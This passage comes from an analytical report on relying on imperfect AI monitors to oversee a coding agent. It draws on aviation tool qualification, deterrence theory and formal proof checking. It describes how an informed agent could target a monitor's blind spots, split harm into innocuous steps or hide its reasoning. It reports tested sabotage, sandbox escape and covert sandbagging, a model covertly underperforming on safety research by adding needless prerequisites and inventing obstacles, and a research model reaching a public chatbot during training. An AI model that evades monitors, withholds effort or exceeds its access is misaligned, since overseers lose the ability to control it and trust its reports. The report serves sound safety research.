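| 2 | 50.5% | 102% of the gain |
| 1 (full knowledge) | 100% | No loss is enough |

An attacker with no knowledge is therefore easy to deter, even when the monitor has a complete blind spot. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) reached a compatible result for firms facing hackers. A detection system benefits the firm only if its detection rate is above a critical value, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. The benefit comes from deterring hackers, not from the improved detection itself.

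Deterrence can restore the first premise, because an agent that wants to avoid detection will avoid at least the errors it expects the monitor to catch. Aviation's tool rules don't account for deterrence, since it can't prevent programming mistakes. But deterrence works only if the agent has something to lose and acts to protect it. People and firms usually fear punishment, but we can't assume that an AI model does. An agent that expects its developer to replace it next month, whatever it does, may have very little to lose.

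Larger penalties may not help either. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the paradox of penalties. When checking takes effort or resources and the auditor decides how often to do it, a larger penalty leads the auditor to check less. The rate of good behaviour doesn't change, because it depends only on the auditor's gains and losses. The company's monitor avoids part of this problem because it checks every change automatically, but the engineers who investigate its alarms could still become less careful if they believed that no agent would risk an attack.

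### When an attack needs many steps

A serious attack may require several steps, each of which the monitor could catch. If the monitor misses each step with probability m, independently of the others, it misses all k steps of an attack with probability m^k. A monitor that misses half of all harmful steps would then miss all five steps of an attack only about 3% of the time. This restores the third premise, because each later step gives the monitor another chance to catch an attack it missed earlier.

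The same arithmetic applies to harm that persists across repeated checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the deficiencies in those 8. The chance of finding a particular deficiency is 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three.

Both calculations assume that each check is independent of the others. If all five steps are of a kind that the monitor never catches, m and m^5 are both 100%. An attacker may also be able to divide the work so that most steps are harmless on their own, as in the earlier example of the error reports. The monitor then has a real chance of catching the attack only at the step that makes the harm visible.

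*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) analyses a gradual version of this contest, in which a strategic agent collects reward until a monitor detects a change in a model's outputs and stops it. The monitor compares the outputs with normal ones and limits its false-alarm rate to α. On average, it needs at least log(1/α) / D outputs to detect the change, where D measures how much each output reveals about the difference. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the minimum is about 460 outputs if D is 0.01, and about 46,000 if D is 0.0001. The agent can therefore act for longer if the outputs change less. This result is more reassuring about harm that builds up through many conspicuous acts than about harm that one subtle act can do.

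Detection also has to come in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected before the inspection fails to serve its purpose. For a slow theft of records, this might be weeks. A command that deletes records without a backup has to be detected before it runs, because detecting it later cannot help the patients.

### A weak monitor compared with none

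Even a monitor with a known blind spot can greatly reduce the harm an attacker does. Qi and colleagues observe that safety measures that fail against determined attackers still prevent many unintended failures. Game theory suggests imperfect checks can limit deliberate harm too.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) gives the example of a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times, but only if the tests reveal no insecure code. The company initially believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would try to insert security flaws. If a misaligned assistant inserted flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, passing every test would reduce the odds that it was misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. A strategic assistant instead picks the rate that gives it the most undetected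 flaws. If it cannot tell the tests from real use and gains nothing from behaving well, the best rate is about one in 1,000. It then passes all the tests about 37% of the time, and when it does, it inserts about ten flaws on average, compared with the 10,000 it could have inserted without any tests.

The benefit is large, but it depends on two conditions. The first is that the assistant cannot recognise the tests. If it can, it behaves well until they are over, and the company cannot use the results to predict its later behaviour. The company's monitor has an advantage because it checks real work, so the agent gains nothing by behaving well only in tests. The second condition is that the company recognises every flaw it sees. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, the most harmful action that carries no risk of detection. A misaligned assistant with this option never behaves properly,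 because the undetectable action always serves it better. The monitor's twentieth kind of harmful change is such an option for any agent that knows about it.

Because a weak monitor is better than none, the fourth premise's limit on damage applies again, provided that the company keeps its other checks and they work as well as before. In the example with ten engineers, an informed attacker had about an 11% chance against the engineers alone. If the company adds the monitor and the engineers keep reading every change, the attacker's best chance stays at 11% if the kind of error the monitor misses is also one engineer's blind spot, and falls to 1% if it is not. If the monitor replaces the engineers, the chance rises to 100%. For level A software, aviation's table separates adding the monitor from replacing the engineers by only one qualification level.

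## How often do AI monitors miss deliberate misbehaviour?

Miss rates published in 2025 and 2026 range from zero to nearly 100%, so they don't give the company the single figure it would like for its monitor. The rate depends mostly on the kind of misbehaviour and on what the monitor can read. Researchers cannot wait for real attacks, so they usually tell a model to misbehave in secret, delete that instruction from the record, and give the rest to a monitor. They report recall, the share of the misbehaviour that the monitor catches, so a recall of 95% means a miss rate of 5%.

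### When the monitored model is more capable

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows between the overseer and the AI it oversees. Language models played four games, each between an attacker and a guard. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. The fourth game, Backdoor Code, is the closest to the company's situation. The attacker hides a flaw in a Python program, which must still pass its original tests but give a wrong output on an input the attacker picks. The guard reads the code, without its comments, and has to spot the flaw.

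The team used the Elo scale from chess to rate each model once as an attacker and once as a guard, then fitted lines relating those ratings to the model's general ability. A player 400 Elo points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. According to the fitted lines, when the attacker is 400 points ahead in general ability, the guard succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is little better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

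These figures describe a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next checker. The chain works only if every check succeeds. The team chose the number of checks that worked best, and the options included a single check, so under the same assumptions a weak monitor that checks the strong model directly can do no better than the chain.

The figures are also projections. In the games of Backdoor Code that the models actually played, even the strongest attackers hardly exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest guards, so nobody observed a guard that won only 10% of the time. Stronger attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Guards were no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it, so in the formula for escaped errors, N rose with the attacker's ability but m did not.

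That is encouraging, but the programs were short, the attackers were following a prompt, and people would often have found the flaws obvious. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. In the other three games, guards gained more from extra ability than attackers did, so the company has a reason to upgrade its monitor whenever it upgrades the agent.

### What a model's written reasoning reveals

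OpenAI has run newer tests on more realistic work. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well monitors could tell what GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, was doing. In one set of tests, the monitor was Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which read Astra's actions, its written reasoning (the text a model produces for itself before it acts), or both. The score combined the share of misbehaviour the monitor caught with the share of innocent work it passed, so a monitor could not do well by flagging everything.

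Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. Astra's reasoning was less useful to them than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out the evidence a monitor needs. When the monitor read only actions, Astra was easier to monitor than Sol. In one test, this was because Astra was worse at hiding the confidential figures it leaked.

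A model that can change how it reasons on request might also be able to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra and estimated that, without writing any reasoning, it can solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for Sol was less than four minutes. The estimate may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training, and the institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

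Later models continue the trend. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called it "very valid" to worry that models could come to disable or completely evade monitors.

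### Visible sabotage and deliberately poor work

OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave, and in most cases told it to do so without being noticed. In the table, "everything" means the monitor read both the reasoning and the actions.

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | What the monitor read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a forbidden target during a hacking test | Reasoning only | Caught every successful attack |
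| The same, with Astra told that a monitor reads its reasoning | Reasoning only | Caught substantially fewer |
| The same | Everything | Caught every successful attack |
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own services during a coding task | Everything | Missed almost none |
| Escape a restricted environment and disable a monitoring process | Everything | Missed none |
| Do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and hide it | Reasoning only | Caught under 11% |
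| The same | Everything, using OpenAI's production monitor | Caught close to none |
| Do badly on software tasks | Everything, using OpenAI's production monitor | Caught under 50% |
| Do badly on software tasks, and hide it | Everything, using OpenAI's production monitor | Caught 2.1% |

The evidence suggests that monitors work well when the misbehaviour requires a conspicuous action that they can see. For example, a model that switches off a monitoring service leaves a command in the record, whatever its reasoning contains. Astra also failed to hide long reasoning. When OpenAI gave it hard maths problems to solve secretly during coding work, a monitor that read everything always noticed.

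Those monitors had advantages that OpenAI's production monitor might not have. OpenAI built one specifically for the sabotage test and accepted that it might raise many false alarms. The maths monitor was looking for irrelevant maths. The production monitor has to handle all kinds of work, and it ranks its alarms by urgency. In the sabotage test, Astra sometimes avoided the top rank, which pages the security team. Even the specialised monitor let through one change that allowed a model to run unmonitored.

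Deliberately poor work leaves no incriminating command, and a monitor has to distinguish it from an honest failure. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Detection was much better with the previous model, Sol. On the questions about dangerous knowledge, the monitor that read only reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate failures, even when OpenAI told Sol to hide them.

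A harmful code change falls between these extremes. The monitor can read the code, but a subtle flaw can look like an ordinary bug. The company's monitor should therefore be better at catching an agent that deletes a database than one that writes a slightly weak security check.

### Covert underperformance on safety research

Astra has also done poor work without being told to. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that it was adding unnecessary prerequisites to safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI described the problem in November in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes it at length. In most of the sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour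 as misalignment.

To measure the effect, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Sol's results were essentially the same for both versions.

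*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, gives more of the analysis. Leaving out the runs in which Astra openly refused reduced the gap from six percentage points to five. Leaving out those in which its reasoning stated an intention to withhold help reduced it only to 4.7. The gap fell to 0.75 points once OpenAI also removed every run whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. A monitor that looked for an admission would therefore have found very little of the problem. Flagging every ethical doubt would have caught more of it, but would also have flagged a lot of honest work.

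Any single session would have looked ordinary, because Astra left about 84% of the items undone even under the capabilities framing. The gap between framings is visible only when many matched tasks are compared. The company cannot make that comparison with its agent's everyday changes, because each one is different.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or influence decisions about its deployment. The simplest explanation is excessive caution, which is consistent with the gap growing by 50% when Astra was instructed to be careful. OpenAI cannot rule out motives that never appeared in Astra's reasoning. The study shows that monitors missed a repeated pattern of withheld effort, which people noticed because their projects had stalled. Without evidence of hostile intent, it does not give a miss rate for an attacking model.

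In 0.25% of the safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of the capabilities requests that employees made in daily use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. The true rates may be higher, because these figures include only cases in which the model wrote the decision down.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor that examines a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, may be able to find what the model leaves out of its reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to translate activations into ordinary text. A second model tries to reconstruct the activations from that text, so the training rewards translations that preserve information.

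The team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the translations indicated this belief more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, but in most of them it almost never appeared in the written reasoning. These results are about awareness of tests, so they don't show how much sabotage the method would catch. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the translations.

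Anthropic already runs monitors based on this kind of translation in production. Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A company could use them only if it had access to its agent's activations, and customers of a hosted model usually don't have that access.

### What a test without misses can show

Several of OpenAI's monitors caught everything in a test, but their true miss rates could still be above zero. If a monitor misses a share m of some kind of misbehaviour, the chance that it catches n independent examples in a row is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

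For 300 examples, this gives the 1% bound mentioned earlier (3/300). A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would still catch all 300 about 4.9% of the time, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. If the monitor missed one of the 300, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

The examples have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. OpenAI's test of escapes from a restricted environment used 40 coding tasks and ten flawed environments. With one independent attempt per task, a perfect score would give an upper bound of about 7% on the miss rate. If attempts in the same environment tended to succeed or fail together, there would be only ten independent trials, and the bound would be about 26%. Repeating the same tasks adds much less information than writing new ones.

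The bound also applies only to the mix of behaviour in the test. If the company's 300 examples consist of 15 from each of twenty kinds, the 1% bound holds for the average over that mix. For any one kind, 15 catches without a miss give a bound of about 18%. The company would need about 300 examples of each kind, or 6,000 in all, to get a 1% bound for each. The bounds for each kind matter more than the average because an attacker can choose the kind the monitor misses most often.

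A small test can easily miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. A test of 300 runs would have contained no falsified labels about 60% of the time.

Some behaviour is absent from test sets because nobody thought to test for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a long-running model. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Attackers that adapt to a monitor also succeed more often than fixed test sets suggest.

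### Monitors in daily use

A monitor that misses less usually raises more false alarms. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with Astra and had its monitor grade the results for severity. The monitor flagged 34 results, or 0.063%, at severity 3 or above, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 13.62% at severity 1 or 2, which covers lesser problems such as overstating success. At those rates, an agent that did 10,000 tasks a month would get about six serious flags and more than 1,300 minor ones.

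These flag rates include correct flags, so they are not false-alarm rates. OpenAI's top grade, severity 4, is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. It had appeared only in false alarms or artificial tests.

False alarms matter more when sabotage is rare. Suppose one change in 10,000 is sabotage, and the monitor catches 90% of sabotage but also flags 1% of harmless changes. Engineers would then investigate about 110 harmless changes for each act of sabotage they found. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, point to computer security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff report burnout. They also cite an Anthropic finding that checking outputs in real time can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model.

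Even so, OpenAI monitors a large share of its models' activity. When it released Astra, it extended monitoring to all of the model's work with tools, for both customers and employees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that monitoring covers its frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment that uses tools. Once a model is in wide use, OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. During training, when it knows less about a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on restricting what the model can access.

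According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a way to reach a public chatbot during training on 20 September 2026. The breach was not a staged test, and the monitoring system alerted staff to it after 15 minutes. They stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The same delay would be far too long to stop a command that deletes hospital records.

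thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement that places six people from Apollo Research inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess several claims, including whether OpenAI's monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion. Apollo will publish two reports, one covering detectability, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

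## When can a simple checker be relied on against a more capable producer?

DO-330 describes an arrangement that closely resembles a weak monitor over a strong model. FAQ D.7, in an appendix, explains how a developer can use a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. The unqualified tool can be large, complicated and poorly understood, and nobody has to show that it works, because the qualified tool verifies its output. The company would like to treat its coding agent as the unqualified tool and its monitor as the qualified one.

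### A TQL-5 checker over an unqualified code generator

Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, works through an example for level A software. A code generator that translates a design model into source code would need TQL-1 if used on its own. Instead, the developer leaves it unqualified and has a second, separately built generator translate the same model. A comparison program looks for differences between the two versions, and only the first generator's code goes into the aircraft. The second generator and the comparison program together count as one checking tool, which can miss an error but not insert one. It therefore falls under criterion 3 and needs only TQL-5.

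This works only if the checking tool covers every verification objective for the code. Among other things, the code has to do what the detailed requirements call for and nothing else, fit the software's architecture, and follow the coding standard. FAQ D.7 calls the tools' ability to satisfy these objectives "key to selecting the overall verification approach". A match between the two versions doesn't satisfy any of them by itself, since both could break the coding standard in the same way. Comparing source code also reveals little about how long the program might take to run or how much memory it might need. Engineers have to verify whatever the tool doesn't cover.

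The checker's requirements may be harder to write than the generator's. A generator's requirements specify the code to produce for each element of the model. The checker needs all of these, reworded so that it reports an error if the code differs, plus further requirements for the coding standard and the other objectives. It must also detect extra code, a requirement that Pothon finds difficult to express except in general terms. A malicious generator would be likely to add such code.

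According to Pothon, developers have used this approach successfully for generators that produce configuration files and databases. These files can be huge, but engineers can specify their exact contents in advance. For source code generated from design models, one tool can seldom verify everything, so teams usually combine several tools with manual reviews. Pothon concludes that using dissimilar tools generally brings very little benefit. This is one engineer's view, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software dropped the subject after failing to agree on it.

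Unlike qualifying the generator, checking an unqualified generator's output also can't justify less testing of the finished code. If the developer dropped other work anyway, the checker would have to be qualified at a higher level, TQL-4.

### Three kinds of exact check

Computer scientists have developed checks that cover every possible input for a stated property. One is translation validation, in which a tool proves, after each translation, that this particular output matches its source. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe such a tool for Copilot, a language (unrelated to the AI assistants of that name) in which NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. A compiler turns each monitor into a program in the language C. The tool, CopilotVerifier, then translates both into logical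 formulas and proves two things:

1. The monitor and the C program start in matching states.
2. If their states match before a step, they raise the same alarms during it, and their states still match afterwards.

Together these show that the two agree at every step, for any sensor readings. The tool found several compiler bugs. In one, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, while Copilot defines it as 0.

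The team built CopilotVerifier in just under a year, whereas proving a whole compiler correct has usually taken several people several years. The task was easier because the generated C contains no loops and closely follows the structure of the original. The tool relies on SMT solvers, so a soundness bug in one of them, of the kind described earlier, could make it accept a bad translation.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks proofs of any statement written in its language. A person or an AI model may search for a proof by any method, but must submit one in which every step follows from earlier results by a fixed rule. A small checker called the kernel recomputes each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work because it doesn't matter if they hallucinate. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model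 has to try again.

The third kind of check deals with deliberate sabotage. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds the code that does both of these things to that copy. The attacker can then delete this code from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong, and recompiling it with the same compiler produces another compromised compiler.

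David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from another origin. The user first compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting program should behave like the suspect compiler, although its machine code differs because a different compiler generated it. The user then compiles the same source again with this new program. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden trick and was built by compiling that source with itself, the final result should be identical to it, bit for bit. A hidden trick would make the two differ. The second compiler can be slow and basic, as long as it compiles this source correctly and does not contain the same trick. Compilation must also give the same output every time. The method shows only that the suspect compiler matches its source. The source could still contain a back door, but people can now find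 it by reading the source.

### Why the producer's skill and intent matter little

If an exact checker works correctly, every output it accepts has the stated property, no matter who produced it or why. Its miss rate for violations of that property is zero even in the worst case, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing which violation to attempt or by trying repeatedly.

The checker can be much less capable than the producer because following a proof is far easier than finding one. It may also reject correct work it cannot process, which delays the producer but lets nothing harmful through.

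The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is an extreme example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), so no reviewer could have read them all.

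The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its mathematical library certified the proof. They worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before:

1. Does the formal statement match the hypothesis that mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
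4. Does it depend on a bug in the kernel?

Only the first question required mathematical judgement, and the statement to be judged is very short. It says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the known ones at the negative even numbers, has real part one half. Experts had already vetted this statement as a definition for Lean's library. Programs answered most of the other questions. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The fastest checker, con-leche, accepted about 1.47 million definitions and theorems in three and a quarter minutes. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, which is a much safer way to fail than NuBuild's.

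Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a coding agent built on Claude. Rubinstein (2026) also used it to check the proof separately in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude was only running other people's programs. Using it would have been a serious weakness if it had been judging its own proof. Dozens of people also compiled the code and got the same exported file.

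Mathematicians could therefore be confident in the proof before anyone could fully explain it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that a team later compressed the Lean version to about 76,000 lines. The shorter proof should be easier to study, but the result was already certain.

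### Proofs about ordinary software

In software, people have to decide what to prove. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a project that Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem announced in October 2026, covering 123 open-source libraries. Many libraries come with fuzz tests, programs that run them on huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version.

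One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzz test is unlikely to try such an input, but a proof has to cover every input within its limits.

The guarantees hold only for the properties proved, and only under the assumptions of each proof. They cover sequential programs compiled for RISC-V and running in a simplified model of Linux. They don't cover most of what the hospitals care about, since a library that never crashes can still return the wrong patient's record.

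### Faults in the checker

An exact checker is a program, so it can have bugs that an attacker could exploit. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers as saying that they released a fix one hour after receiving a formal report.

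People often answer this worry by pointing to the other checkers, but one proof can exploit different bugs in different checkers. The release notes from Lean (2026) describe how Kumar showed this with the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in a second checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reasonably points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another, but this kind of attack doesn't require the checkers to share a bug.

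The code around the kernel can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to accept because of a fault in a function for cutting up text. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. The communities had guarded against such problems by exporting the proof as plain data, which cannot run code, and giving it to several separate checkers.

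The producer's ability matters again wherever the checker has a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) notes that very few serious bugs turned up in Lean's checkers for years, until AI models became good at finding them. Some people now worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner, who created con-leche, has not yet seen an agent do this without being asked.

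Breitner's remedy is to prove the checker itself correct. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, based on standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false statement. Such a proof is feasible because the checker has a narrow task and follows exact rules. No one can write one for a language model that looks for sabotage, because the theorem would need a formal definition of sabotage.

### Errors in the specification

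Even a perfect checker does not help if the specification is wrong. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) argues that the reported success rates of AI theorem provers mix up several things. A proof can be valid even though the formal statement differs from the intended problem or is vacuous, meaning true for trivial reasons. For example, a theorem that "every administrator without a password is locked out" holds automatically if the system model contains no such administrators.

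Mistakes also occur when someone turns ordinary language into formal conditions. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate requirements for nine aerospace systems and found that models occasionally misinterpreted them. Today's models are far more capable, but a misreading is still hard to notice because the verifier may correctly prove the wrong condition and report success.

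Any specification will omit some harmful behaviour. Metz observes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. For example, a proof that a program never sends patient data to an outside address might not cover how long the program takes to reply, and an attacker could leak data through those delays.

An attacking model would look for such gaps, so it must not control the specification. Rute (2025) proposed a suitable division of work for Lean, in which one party writes the theorem and an untrusted agent supplies the proof. At the company, engineers would write the rules and the agent would not be permitted to change them. In the library project, Claude wrote both the specifications and the proofs. It started from existing tests, which limited what it could specify, but someone relying on the proofs against a hostile model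 would still need to read the specifications.

### Which parts of the monitor's work could become exact

An exact check therefore needs a precise specification, coverage of everything that matters, and a checker small enough for people to examine or prove correct. A monitor that judges intent meets none of these requirements, because the company cannot define sabotage precisely, a "pass" doesn't rule out every kind of harm, and nobody can inspect a language model's parameters the way they can inspect a proof checker's kernel. The agent's comments can also mislead the monitor, whereas a kernel ignores any text that isn't part of the proof.

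Parts of the monitor's job have precise specifications. When the agent rewrites a function to make it faster, the old version specifies what the new one should do. Permission rules are another example. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud division has proved security properties of Cedar, its language for writing such rules.

The company could even check which model it is using. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves cryptographically which model generated a reply. A customer who rents a monitor could use the proof to detect whether the laboratory had quietly substituted another model. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, but producing it has an overhead of about 72 times per processor, which is too much for routine use.

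| Question | Possible exact check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the faster function give the same results as the old one? | Proof that the two are equivalent | Mistakes the old function already had |
| Can hostile input crash this library? | Proof covering all inputs within stated limits | Wrong results without a crash |
| Can one ward's staff open another ward's records? | Proof about the permission rules | Whether the rules suit the hospital |
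| Does the running program match the source that engineers approved? | Rebuild it and compare, with diverse double-compiling for the compiler | Harmful code in the approved source |
| Did the intended model produce this verdict? | Cryptographic proof | Whether the verdict is right |
| Did the task call for a longer logout time? | None | The whole question |

The company could still set a limit for the last case, such as a maximum logout time of 30 minutes. An ordinary program would then block the agent's change to eight hours without considering the agent's motive. If nurses needed longer, an engineer would have to change the limit. A person would judge the purpose of a change only when someone asked for an exception.

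Precise rules also seem to help when an AI model does the checking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, in each of which a program broke a rule. When Claude Mythos 5 had to work out the rule from the code, its code review found 11 of the bugs. When the researchers supplied the rule, it found 20. When they asked the model for an informal argument that the code was correct, the total rose from 8 to all 21. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke, whereas a company would have to give its monitor a long list of rules without knowing which ones mattered. The bugs were also not attempts to deceive the model.

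The company should choose which checks to add first based on the monitor's weak spots, since an informed attacker would aim for those. However, the kinds of harm a language model handles worst may be the ones nobody can specify, such as a change that would be harmless if the task had really called for it.

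## Can separation, a second monitor or a clean record make up for a weak monitor?

No exact check can decide whether a task needed a longer logout time, so the company still needs a monitor that uses judgement and is sometimes wrong. DO-330 offers users of imperfect tools some ways to gain confidence in a tool without improving it. They can keep the tool separate from whatever it checks, use two tools instead of one, or cite the tool's past performance. All of these make sense for tools that fail by accident.

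### Separate development

Under FAQ D.7, an applicant who uses a qualified tool to check an unqualified one should make sure that no single error can affect both. Pothon quotes two ways to do this. One is independent development, in which different people build the two tools in separate processes. These people may work for the same organisation, but showing that they are independent may take more development records than the tool's level normally requires. The other is a dissimilar technical approach, in which the checker uses a different method from the tool it checks, as when a student solves an equation and then checks the answer by substituting it back in.

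Pothon adds that the two tools cannot share code components such as libraries. Even two tools written in the same programming language might not count as dissimilar, because a fault in their common compiler could put the same error in both.

Engineers can list the parts that two conventional programs share, but the most important part shared by two language models is probably their training text, which the company cannot inspect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that separate organisations therefore no longer imply separate errors. IEEE 1012, the usual standard for independent verification, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer, but two firms could meet all three conditions while licensing the same model.

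Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share. Buying the monitor from a different laboratory deals with only some of them.

| What the agent and the monitor may share | Does a monitor from another laboratory help? |
|---|---|
| Training text, such as public code | Usually not |
| A common base model, or a model that both learned from | Partly |
| Training methods and safety data | Yes |
| The company's own tools and prompts | No |
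| Reliance on learned judgement instead of fixed rules or proofs | No |
| The same mistaken idea of what the software should do | No |

Ghanem proposes measuring independence for each pair of agent and monitor by dividing the monitor's miss rate on the agent's errors by its miss rate on errors from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the monitor misses 9% of the agent's bugs and 3% of the bugs that engineers plant, the ratio is 3, and the agent's errors are unusually hard for this monitor to detect.

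While the engineers still read every change, the company could estimate this ratio for ordinary bugs. To estimate it for sabotage, the company would have to ask the agent to write harmful changes as a test. An agent that intended harm would have a reason to withhold its best attacks from the test, so a ratio near 1 would not be very reassuring.

### Errors that language models share

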